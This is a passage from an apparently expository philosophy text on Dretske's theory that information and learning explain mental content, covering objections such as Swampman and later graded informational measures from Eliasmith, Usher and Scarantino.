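This also helps answer an objection to Dretske's earlier theory. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* argues that a perfect correlation can yield knowledge if someone infers something from it or interprets it as a sign, but that a theory of what information fundamentally is cannot rely on inference or interpretation without assuming a homunculus. In the model, no one has to interpret A. Pecking has better results when A is on, and these results strengthen the connection.

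Scattering the food has a different effect once the bird has finished training and its weights no longer change. A still promotes pecking as much as before, but the average payoff when A is on drops from 0.8 to 0. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* recommends showing that information matters through interventions like this one, which change the information a sensory state conveys but not its causal role. For the trained bird, the information matters to whether pecking succeeds, but it no longer affects whether the bird pecks, as it did while the weight was forming.

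### The same weight without the learning

An engineer could build a robot bird with the same two states and set A's weight to 0.52 by hand. The robot would peck in the same circumstances as an average trained bird, but the structuring cause would be different. Its weight is 0.52 because the engineer believed that A accompanied food. If her belief had been false, she would still have set the same weight, but a real bird would probably not have acquired it.

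The difference can also appear later, if the bird is still learning. Suppose the surroundings change so that A is now wrong 90% of the time. After ten more trials, the bird's expected weight falls from 0.52 to −0.34, so A discourages pecking. The robot, if its weight is fixed, keeps pecking when A is on and usually finds nothing.

Dennett (1994) described a harder case in another paper in the same issue, *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*. The paper was about Cog, a humanoid robot under construction at MIT that was supposed to learn from a long artificial infancy. Dennett expected Cog to have a series of successors, and explained that engineers could often build what one robot had learned into the next. Suppose they did this with a weight like the bird's. The second robot would have its weight because a state of that type had been correlated with food, unlike a robot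 whose weight came from an engineer's guess. But the correlation would have occurred in the first robot's life, so the second robot would be more like Dretske's moths, which inherit a useful response to bats.

Dennett was suspicious of giving such differences much importance. He used the term "origin chauvinism" for the view that something's history gives it a special inner property that an indistinguishable counterpart lacks. In the discussion printed with Dennett's paper, Dretske asked whether it mattered for a system to be situated in an environment. Dennett had seemed to imply that two identical systems would both be conscious even if only one was situated, but later seemed to treat being situated as essential. Dennett replied that even an atom-for-atom duplicate would have to be in some environment, and that it would be situated as soon as it acted.

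They were discussing consciousness rather than meaning, but a similar disagreement arises about the bird. A duplicate of a trained bird would have the same weight of 0.52, and once it began pecking, its state A would correlate with food. Dennett's answer suggests that this correlation should be enough for meaning. But for Dretske, the correlation that explains a weight has to come before the weight, and the duplicate has no earlier correlation to explain its weight.

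### What mutual information leaves out

The model gives correlation a causal role, but it does not show that mutual information is the right measure of correlation. The table below compares the two for states that match the presence of food more or less often, when food is present half the time.

| How often the state matches food | Mutual information with food | Expected weight after ten trials |
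|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | −0.52 |

(The values 0.53 and 0.52 are close only by coincidence.) The state in the last row is usually on when there is no food and off when there is. It has as much mutual information with food as A does, but learning makes it inhibit pecking. As *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* points out, two states can be strongly dependent whether one makes the other more or less probable. Mutual information does not measure the sign of the relation, but the sign determines whether the state should make the bird peck.

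A state that marks the absence of food can still be useful. If the bird does better by flying on when there is no food, learning could make this state cause the bird to fly on. So high mutual information means that a state could help the bird choose between movements, but it doesn't determine which movement the state should produce.

Mutual information can also be positive when learning has no effect. Suppose food is present only one time in ten, and A is still right 90% of the time, whether or not there is food. As we saw earlier, A then has 0.21 bits of mutual information with food, but when A is on, the chance of food is only one half. The average payoff of pecking is then 0, and so is the expected weight. When A is off, there is almost certainly no food, but the bird can't learn this because this learning rule changes the weight only when A is on.

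The opposite can happen when food is plentiful. If food is present on 90% of occasions, whether or not B is on, pecking when B is on has an average payoff of 0.8. B's expected weight after ten trials is then 0.52, the same as A's in the original example, although B has no mutual information with food. Under this learning rule, carrying information is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to gain control of a movement.

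Dretske has a good reply to the case of plentiful food. As with the rat whose food dropped at random, B gains control of a movement, but not because of what B indicates. To find out how much of a weight the correlation explains, we can ask what the weight would have been without it. B's weight would have been the same. A's expected weight in these surroundings would have been 0.64 without the correlation, so the correlation accounts for only about 0.1 of A's actual weight, and the abundance of food accounts for the rest. Mutual information is helpful here because it is zero exactly when two variables are independent, which means there is no correlation that could explain a weight. Rescorla's rats may have been sensitive to something like this comparison, since a tone did not make them stop pressing the bar when shocks also came without the tone.

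The harm done by mistakes matters too. Suppose that the things the bird mistakes for food are poisonous, so pecking when there is no food has a payoff of −9 instead of −1. In the original surroundings, the average payoff when A is on is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, so A gains no weight on average. Its mutual information with food is still 0.53 bits, because mutual information in communication theory doesn't depend on how harmful an error is. Dennett made a related point about the touch sensors on Cog's skin. A gentle touch and a sharp pain might produce the same packet of information, and the difference would lie in what the robot's central system did with it.

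One could respond by counting only the information that helps a system achieve its goals. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) describes several such theories, in which information about tomorrow's share prices is meaningful to a trader because it would help her make money. It objects that these theories take the goal from outside the system, so they cannot ground meaning in the system's own properties. The payoffs in the model have the same weakness, since the modeler chooses them. However, it is a fact about a real bird that some results strengthen its connections and others weaken them, and Dretske had already used this fact to explain desire. His account therefore has a source for the bird's goals, but this source is separate from mutual information.

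Mutual information also does not determine which of several correlated conditions a state is about, and it tends to favour the nearest one. Suppose A responds to food by its look. The look goes with food 95% of the time, and A matches the look about 94.4% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, A matches food 90% of the time, as before. A has about 0.69 bits of mutual information with the look and only 0.53 with the food. In general, if a state depends on a distal condition only through a proximal one, it cannot have more mutual information with the distal condition than with the proximal one.

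Learning partly makes up for this. If the look were no longer correlated with food, A would still have 0.69 bits of mutual information with the look, but its expected weight would be 0. An explanation of the weight therefore has to include food. It also has to include the look, because A would gain no weight if it stopped responding to the look. The causal explanation thus seems to include more than one candidate for what A is about, just as Stich found several candidates for what the rat's state is about in the Skinner box.

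### A return to averages?

Dretske's 1994 proposal used mutual information, which is an average, although he had rejected averages as a basis for content in 1981. The two works answer different questions. The 1981 definition was about the content of a single signal, whereas the 1994 proposal was about why a type of internal state controls a type of movement. An average suits the later question better because learning depends on many occasions. The weight in the model is a running average of past payoffs and the starting value of 0. The latest payoffs count most, and the starting value matters less and less.

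A bigger change is in how reliable a signal has to be. A is not reliable enough to meet the 1981 definition, but its correlation with food is strong enough to explain why it controls pecking. Dretske had already relaxed the requirement for indicators in the 1980s, and a measure that comes in degrees fits the looser requirement better than the 1981 definition does.

Chater found the link between Dretske's 1981 account and communication theory loose, and *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* calls it illusory. That criticism seems fair for the 1981 definition but applies less well to the 1994 paper, in which Dretske relied on mutual information, one of communication theory's central quantities.

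Stephen Francis Mann also thinks that Dretske failed to extend communication theory properly beyond its original setting, but he rejects the claim that the quantity of information is irrelevant to meaning. The model partly supports him. If food is present half the time and a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, then among states that occur more often when food is present, those with more mutual information gain more control over pecking. But the quantity does not determine what these states are about. A state with 0.19 bits of mutual information with food is a less reliable sign of food than one with 0.53 bits, but both could have the content that there is food here.

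## Does meaning really explain behaviour? Objections and replies since 1988

The model of the learning bird shows how a correlation could affect what an animal does. Dretske wanted to establish the stronger claim that what a state *means* helps to explain behaviour. In his theory, meaning differs from correlation. The rat's state C means that the light is on because C has the function of indicating the light, and it keeps that meaning even when a fault in the eye triggers it in the dark. Critics replied that the correlation explains what the rat does and that the meaning adds nothing to the explanation.

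### Does the meaning come too late?

Ludwig presents the problem as one of timing. C acquires the function of indicating the light, and with it its meaning, only once it has come to cause pressing because it indicated the light. The meaning therefore cannot explain how C came to cause pressing. The explanation for the wiring is that C indicated the light during training. Lynne Rudder Baker made a similar objection in 1991.

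The timing problem arises because, on Dretske's theory, C has meaning only once it has been recruited. He could solve it by dropping this requirement and saying that C represents the light simply because it once indicated the light, but then representation would no longer be rare. Almost anything that lasts has indicated something in the past, so puddles and rusty nails would have representational states too.

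Ludwig also argues that the explanation becomes nonsense if we substitute Dretske's definition. "C causes pressing because C represents the light" becomes "C causes pressing because (C causes some movement because it indicated the light)". Ludwig assumes that whatever explains why C causes pressing also explains why C causes some movement or other. The fact in brackets would then have to explain why C causes some movement, but it already includes both the fact that C does so and the explanation. This assumption is doubtful. A restaurant running out of white wine may explain why a customer ordered red without explaining why she ordered wine at all. The argument from timing does not need the assumption.

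Dretske replied to Ludwig at a conference in 1991 that a state's meaning points us to the earlier fact that caused the wiring, but does not itself cause it. Ludwig asked why people would not simply mention the earlier fact. One answer is that they usually don't know the details. Someone who calls a red patch of skin a sunburn tells us that the sun caused it, even if she doesn't know which afternoon it happened. The word helps explain why the skin is red, even though an identical burn from a lamp would peel the same way. Similarly, someone who says "the rat thinks the light is on" could be telling us that some state controls the rat's paw because of an earlier connection with the light. This makes talk of beliefs informative, but it means conceding that the meaning itself is not a cause.

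Dretske had already conceded something similar in a 1990 paper that *It Is What You Think* discusses. He accepted that an event that lacked the meaning but was otherwise the same would have exactly the same effects in similar circumstances. He held that meaning instead helps to explain why events of one type, whenever they occur, cause events of another type.

Dretske later compared beliefs to the coins in a vending machine. The machine responds to a coin's size, shape and density, and a worthless disc with the same properties would also produce a drink, so the coin's value seems irrelevant to what the machine does. But that value helps to explain why somebody built a machine that responds to discs of that size. If the government withdrew the coin, the old machines would still accept it, but manufacturers would stop making machines that did. The comparison fits his theory well, including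 the problem of timing, because the machine's design depends on what coins were worth at the time.

Fodor called the fear that meaning has no effects "epiphobia", after *epiphenomenon*, the philosophical term for a by-product that causes nothing. Dennett was less worried. He thought meanings could not directly make things happen, but learning and evolution could put them in "reliable pre-established harmony" with the brain structures that do.

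In 1995, Colin Allen used an analogy with money to argue that meaning plays a larger role. A forged $20 bill buys as much as a real one, but both have buying power only because most bills are real. If forgeries were everywhere, shopkeepers might refuse all bills. Similarly, C can make the rat press in the dark because C has usually accompanied the light, and if C began to occur mostly in the dark, the rat would eventually stop pressing. But this supports the importance of the correlation rather than the meaning, because C means the same thing in the dark as in the light.

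*It Is What You Think* argues that all these replies concede too much, because they accept that only what is inside the head can produce behaviour. In its example, Thrifty Theo wants charcoal briquets for his grill. He could not recognize a briquet and does not know what briquets are made of, but he can find a dealer in the phone book and rely on the dealer's knowledge. If his community used the word "briquet" for something else, he would come home with something else. The effects of his desire therefore depend on his surroundings as well as his brain. The argument is persuasive as long as we describe his behaviour as buying briquets, but it does not help explain why his finger moves down a page of the phone book. It also relies on the meanings of other people's words, which a naturalist would still have to explain.

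### Physiology and the correlation

According to Ludwig, Dretske later agreed that he had not clearly separated two worries. The first is that physiology already explains everything an animal does, so psychology has nothing to explain. Terence Horgan called this the problem of the explanatory exclusion of psychology, a special case of a problem Jaegwon Kim had raised about explanation in general. The second is that meaning depends on things outside the head, so it seems to be in the wrong place to affect muscles. Dretske agreed that his account should mainly address the second.

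The distinction between triggering and structuring causes does not answer the first objection. A physiologist could in principle explain both how training changed the rat's nerve connections and how those connections now move its paw. Ludwig's own solution is that explanations at different levels need not compete. For example, we can explain why a computer does not sink through a desk by saying that the desk is solid, or by describing the electrical forces between the two surfaces. Both explanations are correct, because the desk's microscopic structure accounts for its solidity and for the forces.

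Ludwig's point can be used to defend the role Dretske gives the correlation, though Ludwig did not offer it as a defence of Dretske. Each time the bird finds food after pecking, the food physically affects a connection in its brain. The correlation determines how often this happens when state A is on. A complete physiological account of training would include these events, so it would show how the correlation made a difference rather than replace the correlation as an explanation. The argument from timing blocks only the further step from what a state indicated to what it means, so it does not threaten this part of the theory either.

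Some defenders of resemblance theories, on which a representation must in some way be like what it represents, object to the correlational part of Dretske's account. They point out that the metal strip in a thermostat bends by an amount that matches the room's temperature. The thermostat would still work if the strip's shape matched the temperature without the temperature causing it to, but it would fail if the temperature heated the strip without changing its shape. They conclude that the match, not the causal connection, explains why the thermostat works.

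This is a good objection to theories on which a state is about whatever causes it, but Dretske's indicators need only a regular connection with some condition. If a strip heats up without bending, its shape has no mutual information with the temperature, so a correlational theory also predicts that the thermostat will fail. The example does show that a state has to carry information in a form the rest of the mechanism can use, since a circuit that closes when the strip bends cannot use the strip's warmth.

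### Why must it be learning?

In *Do-It-Yourself Understanding* (1992), Dennett asked why learning could give a state the right kind of role but evolution could not. He accepted history as a source of meaning, but objected that Dretske counted only what an individual had learned and left out the evolution of its species. Dretske required the wiring to result from what had happened to the animal itself. Dennett thought of human minds as products of natural selection, so it seemed odd to him to deny meaning to whatever selection had wired.

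*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* uses poisonous dart frogs to reconstruct one of Dretske's reasons. Some of these frogs are so deadly that a predator that tried one would not survive to learn from it, so predators that avoid them must have an innate aversion to their bright colours. If some of these predators were isolated where the only brightly coloured frogs were harmless mimics, they would still avoid the frogs, just as Dretske's moths would still dive if there were no bats. Dretske concluded that such behaviour depends on the stimulus and not on the information it carries. Learned behaviour usually changes when the information does, as when a rat stops pressing a bar that no longer brings food.

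The same article notes that habits are a common exception. Once a response has become a habit, the animal keeps producing it without further reward. This is a problem for Dretske because a habit satisfies only one of his two reasons for favouring learning. A rat that presses a bar out of habit is wired that way because of what its own internal state once indicated, but it no longer adjusts if the light stops predicting food. The rat still has a belief about the light if its history is what counts, but it is like the isolated predators if what counts is sensitivity to information. Dretske's theory of meaning requires the first answer, so the predators' failure to adjust cannot by itself disqualify them.

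The boundary between innate and learned behaviour also matters less if learning can take over innate wiring. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, interprets Dretske as allowing this. On his reading, a state can become a representation when reinforcement either creates its control over behaviour or maintains control that was originally innate. A chick born with a tendency to peck at small round things might then acquire a simple belief about food without changing its behaviour, because pecking at them kept getting it food.

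*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* proposes a more lenient test, under which information need only explain the *success* of behaviour, not its occurrence. Scattering the food after the bird's training made its pecking less successful, and replacing poisonous frogs with mimics would make the predators' avoidance less successful too.

Flower growers intervene on plants in a similar way. Many plants use the length of the night as a guide to the season. Their light-sensitive proteins respond when daylight returns, which helps time their flowering. Growers can use artificial light to make these plants flower out of season. The proteins still trigger flowering as they normally would, but the return of light no longer correlates with the right season.

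So information can help explain innate behaviour, and biologists who study animal senses already use it this way. For instance, they describe moths as using information from bat calls, although the moths' escape manoeuvres are innate. The proposal does not quite answer Dretske, because he wanted to know why the plant flowers at all when its internal state occurs, and the test explains only why flowering then is or is not useful. But it removes his reason for thinking that information no longer explains behaviour once the wiring has evolved. It also supports the correlational basis of his theory while weakening the special status he gave to learning.

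### A man with no past

The best-known objection to the appeal to history uses an example that the philosopher Donald Davidson gave in 1987 to support his own historical view. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks from the swamp to Davidson's house and appears to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson argued that Swampman could not recognize them, because he had never met them, and that he had no thoughts at all.

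On Dretske's theory, Swampman has no beliefs when he walks out of the swamp. Some state in his brain makes him turn towards the house, but it did not acquire that role by indicating anything. Dretske accepted this, and in his 1995 book, *Naturalizing the Mind*, he extended the theory to conscious experience. He then accepted an even stranger consequence, that Swampman would have no experiences and so would feel no pain if he stubbed his toe, even though he would shout.

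Dretske's 1995 theory gives evolution a larger role than his 1988 theory did. Dretske held that natural selection gives the senses their functions, and that these functions determine how an experience represents the world. Evolution can therefore supply the functions behind a newborn animal's experiences before the animal has learned anything. Beliefs and concepts still depend on individual learning. Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history.

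Dretske defended this conclusion by imagining that lightning in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his car, a Toyota Tercel. The duplicate has what looks like a fuel gauge. If its pointer does not move as the tank empties, nothing has gone wrong, because nobody gave the pointer the job of showing the fuel level. The comparison is effective against the idea that function depends only on physical structure, but it is less convincing about pain, because many people are more confident that Swampman would feel something than they are of any theory about functions.

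Ludwig offers a less exotic version. If you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still feel able to say that you opened the window because you wanted fresh air. The explanation would not seem to depend on your having learned anything. Ludwig adds that the person could be 30 years old, as long as learning had not recruited any internal states. Dretske's supporters can object that the example assumes such a person would have wants and beliefs, which Dretske denied. Ludwig replies that the example makes sense to us, and that this is some evidence against a theory that makes it impossible.

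Part of the difficulty would soon disappear if the duplicate could learn. Suppose lightning creates a copy of the bird from the previous section after its ten trials with state A on. The copy's state A has a weight of 0.52 by accident. If the copy keeps learning by the same rule in the same surroundings, its expected weight after ten more trials is 0.70. About 0.18 of this is left over from the accident and 0.52 comes from payoffs the copy itself received, so the correlation between A and food now explains most of the weight. If reinforcement can give a function to a state that already controlled behaviour, as Rupert's reading allows, the copy would begin to have simple beliefs after a few pecks.

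Swampman might also acquire beliefs quite quickly through learning, although his behaviour would hardly change as he did so, which is odd. He could not acquire experiences this way, because learning would not give him an evolutionary past.

None of this counts against the theory's correlational basis. Swampman's internal states would depend on his surroundings in the same ways as Davidson's would have, so a theory that used only present correlations could attribute beliefs to him at once. But it would need another account of error, because Dretske used history to explain how a state could have the function of indicating one thing while responding to others. Without that history, the disjunction problem returns.

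### Does the theory fit what psychologists know about learning?

Dretske's account also makes the empirical assumption that nervous systems contain separate indicators and that learning connects them to movements because of what they indicate. Lockery and Stich found good evidence for the components. Vernon Mountcastle's recordings had shown that some cells respond to particular kinds of touch, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells that respond to particular visual stimuli. Researchers since Charles Sherrington had also known that stimulating certain parts of the brain and spinal cord produces twitches, scratches and blinks. Such regions could be where indicators gain control of movements.

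To explain how learning connects an indicator to a movement, they relied on the *Aplysia* experiments, which involved *classical conditioning*, the kind of learning Pavlov studied. In classical conditioning, the animal learns to make a movement that the shock or food already produced. The rat in the Skinner box learns by *operant conditioning*, in which the reward depends on what the animal does, so many different movements could become connected to a given indicator.

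Lockery and Stich argued that these differences do not matter for Dretske's purposes. In both cases there are many possible connections, and learning selects the one that starts from an indicator of whatever goes with the reward or shock. They noted that theorists could already build models of more complex learning, including operant conditioning, from the mechanism found in the slug. The comparison seems fair for the indicators, but it leaves out the choice among movements, which Dretske needed to explain desire.

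Lockery and Stich had a more serious doubt about whether the evidence shows that explanations of animal behaviour need a notion of representation. They had argued that to explain why one bird avoids viceroys and another does not, we need to know each bird's history and what its internal states indicated. This supports Dretske's view that correlation and history both belong in the explanation. But such an explanation does not mention representation or imply that a state is ever mistaken. Lockery and Stich left it to future research to decide whether such a notion is needed.

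Human behaviour creates a further problem for an account based on conditioning, because a belief has no fixed effect on what people do. Ludwig gives the example of believing that someone has insulted you. If you are timid, you may do nothing, and if you are quick-tempered, you may return the insult, hit the person or plot their downfall. You may also react differently next week. On Dretske's basic account, a state's meaning explains only the movement that learning recruited it to produce, not other movements the state later causes.

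Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a general role, in which its effects depend on the other states present. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could give a state such a role. A reward affects an animal by stimulating its senses, and it is hard to see how this could shape a role that depends on what the state indicates about distant things.

Rupert's example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles makes the idea of a general role more plausible. These cells are not tied to any one movement. They help the brain represent a table, and a person who sees the table may put a cup on it or push it against the door to keep out intruders. Rupert also mentions learning methods more powerful than simple reward, such as backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Such a method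 can shape one unit's contribution to many different outputs. This answers the complaint that recruitment ties a state to a single movement, but it answers Ludwig's point about distance less completely, because the error signal also has to reach the network from somewhere nearby.

### Representations or relays?

William Ramsey argued in 2007 that indicators do not function as representations even when they have been recruited. He compared them to the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement carries the information that somebody has pulled the trigger, and the gunmaker put the pin there because of this dependable connection. But the pin only passes on a push, so it would be strange to explain the shot by saying that the pin *represented* the trigger as having moved. Ramsey thought that a nerve cell that fires in response to a stimulus and sets off a reflex is a similar relay.

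He made the same point about a man who plants a tree to shade his porch on sunny afternoons. The man chooses the spot because a tree there makes shade more probable. He is using the kind of dependence that Dretske called information, but the tree does not inform him of anything.

Rupert finds a flaw in one form of this argument. Indication occurs throughout nature, and so, the argument goes, it cannot give anything a distinctively representational role. But electrostatic forces also occur throughout nature, and biologists still use them to explain how cells copy DNA. A common ingredient can have a special role in the right system. Rupert therefore proposes three conditions for an indicator to be a *mental* representation:

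- It belongs to a larger system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide that behaviour partly because it tracks the thing it represents, so that it contributes to behaviour concerning that very thing.
- It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as certain kinds of learning.

The shade tree fails these conditions, but an internal state of the man may meet them. Suppose this state responds to cool temperatures, among other things. If moving under a tree when the state is active makes him more comfortable, learning can strengthen the state's influence on where he goes. The state could then represent coolness and later contribute to his decision to plant another tree.

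Ramsey told Rupert that his main concern was different. He thinks that indicators inside a cognitive system still do the same work as the firing pin, and that both are relays. Rupert's first and third conditions do not seem to answer this, since a component of an intelligent machine could still be a relay. The second is more promising, because a firing pin does not direct anything towards the trigger. Rupert's example is a unit in a man's brain that tracks his acquaintance John. The unit contributes to the man's greeting John and to his handing over something that John asked last week to borrow. It would be hard to explain why these activities go together without mentioning that the unit tracks John.

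Rupert also uses this example to explain error. If the man says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, one could claim that the unit means "John or Tom" and that the greeting was correct. Rupert replies that this reading, like a statistical model fitted too closely to a small data set, accounts for every greeting so far but will probably predict new behaviour badly. That is a reasonable answer for an isolated slip, but if the man always took Tom for John, "John or Tom" would keep predicting his greetings well.

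The test of intervening on information answers Ramsey more directly. Some molluscs close their shells when a shadow falls on them. The shadow is harmless, but a predator is more likely to be near when one falls. If the molluscs spread to a habitat without predators, shadows will still make them close their shells, but every closure will be a false alarm. The reflex's success therefore depends on what shadows indicate, as well as on how they cause the shell to close. A firing pin's success depends only on whether the gun fires, not on any further correlation.

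The test is of limited use for a pupil that shrinks in bright light, because the pupil is adjusting to the light itself and we cannot separate the stimulus from something further that it indicates. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* counts this reflex as using information anyway, mainly because it has the same sender-receiver structure as other reflexes. The test may also be too permissive. A mousetrap's catch responds to movement of the bait, and the trap succeeds only where that movement indicates a mouse. In a house where only the wind moves the bait, the trap will snap shut on nothing. By this standard, the movement of the catch carries information that explains the trap's success, although the catch looks as much like a relay as the firing pin does.

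### Can learning turn correlation into content?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a more basic objection. They are enactivists, who understand the simplest forms of cognition as an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, without internal states that have content. In a 2013 book, they use the term "hard problem of content" for the question of how natural relations could amount to content. They reply to Dretske that correlation is not content, even when combined with a history of selection.

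Gualtiero Piccinini criticized the book in a blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, and both its authors took part in the online debate that followed. Cameron Buckner defended Dretske there, replying that Dretske had never treated correlation alone as content and had always added learning, which is a natural process. The correlation also makes a difference to behaviour, since a state that had not correlated with a certain condition would not have gained control of the movement. Hutto answered that if the state has no content before learning selects it, it is unclear why the selection should produce any. Buckner thought nothing more was necessary, because learning requires information but not content.

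The disagreement seems to be about whether a function to indicate is enough for truth and falsity. A heart that stops has failed at its function of pumping blood, but it has not represented anything falsely. Hutto and Myin can ask why a state that fails to indicate food should be any different. Dretske's best answer is that the state's function is to indicate a particular condition, the presence of food, and that the animal acts as though food is present. A heart's failure involves no such condition. This makes it natural to compare the state's failure to a false belief, but the comparison will not be conclusive for someone who thinks falsity requires more.

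Piccinini suspected that the dispute was becoming one about words. Cognitive scientists call such states representations, and he asked whether Hutto and Myin would prefer the word "schmepresentations". He also thought their argument proved too much, because they accept that language has content, and they cannot explain language either if nothing natural can produce content. Hutto replied that he and Myin had not offered a decisive argument against representations. They claimed only that nobody yet had a finished theory of content, so researchers should not dismiss enactivism for doing without content. He also denied that the dispute was about words, since the two sides disagree about what properties cognition involves.

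Hutto and Myin object that one part of the world does not literally indicate another, and Ramsey objects that a tree does not tell anyone anything. Dretske used such words informally, but he defined information in terms of probability. Rupert agrees with Dretske that a scientist may define a relation and then find out whether it helps to explain the data, even if it lacks some features that people associate with the ordinary word.

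Hutto and Myin also expect content to be as fine-grained as thought. Alex, for example, may believe that Hesperus appears in the evening but deny that Phosphorus does, although both names refer to Venus. Rupert suggests that Alex has two internal symbols with the same content but different connections to his other symbols, so only one leads him to say "appears in the evening". Buckner accepts a similar limit and is willing to say that two simple concepts have the same content if they carry exactly the same information.

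Both replies keep correlation as the basis of meaning but use it to explain less. Correlation with the world determines only what Alex's symbols refer to, and the differences between his beliefs come from how the symbols work together. The test of intervening on information does not settle the matter either, because Hutto and Myin can agree that the molluscs' reflex succeeds because shadows correlate with predators. They already accept that organisms respond to correlations, and would deny only that a mollusc closing its shell where there are no predators has represented something falsely.

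## Graded measures of information as theories of content, 2000 to 2026

By 1994 Dretske had accepted that information comes in degrees, but a state that shares 0.53 bits of information with the presence of food also shares information with many other conditions. From 2000 onwards, several philosophers and psychologists looked for a rule to determine which of these imperfectly correlated conditions is the state's content.

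Graded theories kept Dretske's starting point but dropped his 1981 requirement of a probability of 1. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, attribute his account's loss of support to two familiar problems: real signals rarely meet that requirement, and it leaves no room for misrepresentation. Scarantino adds that the requirement does not fit how scientists talk. Biologists say that a vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about eagles, and that tracks in the snow carry information about deer, although neither sign makes the animal's presence certain.

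If a signal only had to raise the probability of something to be about it, signals would be about too many things. Activity in the light-sensitive cells of the eye makes it more probable that photons are striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, that the animal is awake and that the shops are open. By this standard, the activity would be about all of these.

### The best match

Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and theoretical neuroscientist, proposed in his 2000 dissertation that the events that determine the content of a neural response are the causally related set with "the highest statistical dependence with the neural states under all stimulus conditions". Two events are statistically dependent if the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other.

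Eliasmith measured this dependence from both the experimenter's side and the animal's. An experimenter controls the stimulus and can find out how probable a response is given that stimulus, while the animal has only its own response and needs to know how probable the stimulus is given that response. He complained that neuroscientists pay too much attention to the experimenter's side. His requirement of a causal link is less important and mainly excludes cases such as two states in one brain that correlate only because they have a common cause.

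In 2001 the psychologist Marius Usher gave a similar idea an exact form. He started from mutual information, but used the quantity for a single pair of outcomes instead of the average. An internal state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if, for every other candidate Sⱼ and every other state Rⱼ,

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) and P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

The inequality on the left compares things in the world, and requires Sᵢ to be the most effective trigger of the state. The one on the right compares internal states, and requires Rᵢ to be the best evidence for Sᵢ. Suppose an animal has one state, DOG, that responds mostly to dogs, and another, MAMMAL, that responds to nearly everything with fur. Over 100 encounters they behave like this (the numbers are invented):

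| | 20 dogs | 30 foxes | 50 squirrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOG is on | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| MAMMAL is on | 19 | 27 | 45 |

Dogs are the most effective trigger of DOG, turning it on 90% of the time, compared with 20% for foxes. They are also the most effective trigger of MAMMAL, at 95%. But the probability that a dog is present is 18/24, or 0.75, when DOG is on, and 19/91, or 0.21, when MAMMAL is on. Usher's comparison of states therefore assigns dogs to DOG rather than MAMMAL. DOG's responses to the six foxes that turn it on are errors, which the 1981 definition could not allow.

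Usher's comparison of triggers also gives some protection against either-or contents such as "dog or fox". A dog or fox turns DOG on in 24 of 50 cases (48%), well below the 90% for dogs alone. A mixed category's rate is always an average of its members' rates, so it can never exceed the highest of them.

This protection creates a problem for MAMMAL. The rate for mammals in general is 91%, which is lower than the 95% for dogs, and dogs are already assigned to DOG, so on a strict reading MAMMAL represents nothing.

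### Changing the odds

In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin loosened the 1981 account in a different way, without using probabilities. Dretske had required a law connecting signal and source, which implied that the signal would not have occurred if the condition had been absent. Cohen and Meskin kept this counterfactual and dropped the law. On their account, r's being G carries information about s's being F if r would not have been G had s not been F. They also required the counterfactual to be non-vacuous, so a signal carries no information about conditions that could not have been otherwise.

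Cohen and Meskin's counterfactual definition of information doesn't mention what the receiver knows, so it avoids the circle in Dretske's definition. In 2008 Hilmi Demir defended conditional probabilities against their proposal, arguing that it had no real advantage over them, and Cohen and Meskin replied. For imperfect signals, at least, the counterfactual seems worse than a conditional probability. Suppose the food detector comes on when there is food, and nine times in ten it would have stayed off if there had been none. The counterfactual can't express that probability, because it is either true or false.

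Scarantino put a change in probability at the centre of his theory. On his definition, a signal carries *incremental natural information* about a condition when it changes how probable that condition is, given some background data d. In Dretske's notation, the test is whether

P(s is F | r is G, d) ≠ P(s is F | d).

A signal can raise or lower the probability of a condition, so it can also carry information against that condition. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Scarantino notes that calling a hypothesis well supported can mean either that the evidence has raised its probability or that its probability is now high. Scarantino measures the change in bits, as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, and reports the new probability separately. The food detector shows why both are useful.

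| | Food present half the time | Food present one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of food beforehand | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability once the detector is on | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Change in support for food | 0.85 bits | 2.32 bits |

When food is scarce, a signal from the detector raises the probability of food by a much larger factor, yet an animal that trusts the signal will be wrong half the time. Scarantino defines a signal's informational content as the full list, for every state the source might be in, of how much the signal changes that state's probability and what the new probability is. When food is present half the time, the detector's signal raises the probability of food to 0.9, a change of 0.85 bits, and lowers the probability of no food to 0.1, a change of −2.32 bits. Weighting these two changes by the new probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which is again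 the mutual information.

Some philosophers think that a signal cannot carry information about something that isn't so. Ruth Millikan, who explains content mainly by biological function, holds that black clouds are a sign of rain only when rain follows. Scarantino answers with the example of a patient whose chances of having dengue, measles or flu are each 0.1. In the example, fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99, leaves flu at just over 0.1 and lowers dengue to 0.0001. If the patient has dengue, Millikan would have to call the fever a sign of dengue, although it was very strong evidence against it.

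This reply is convincing about evidence, but by dropping the demand for truth it also removes the possibility of error. When the detector comes on and there is no food, food had still become more probable, so the signal's content was not false. Scarantino accepts this. He was describing the natural information that others could use to build a theory of representation. He also gave up two of Dretske's aims. Information of this kind does not yield knowledge in the traditional sense, and it depends on background data, as a car's speed depends on the observer, but it is objective once the data are fixed.

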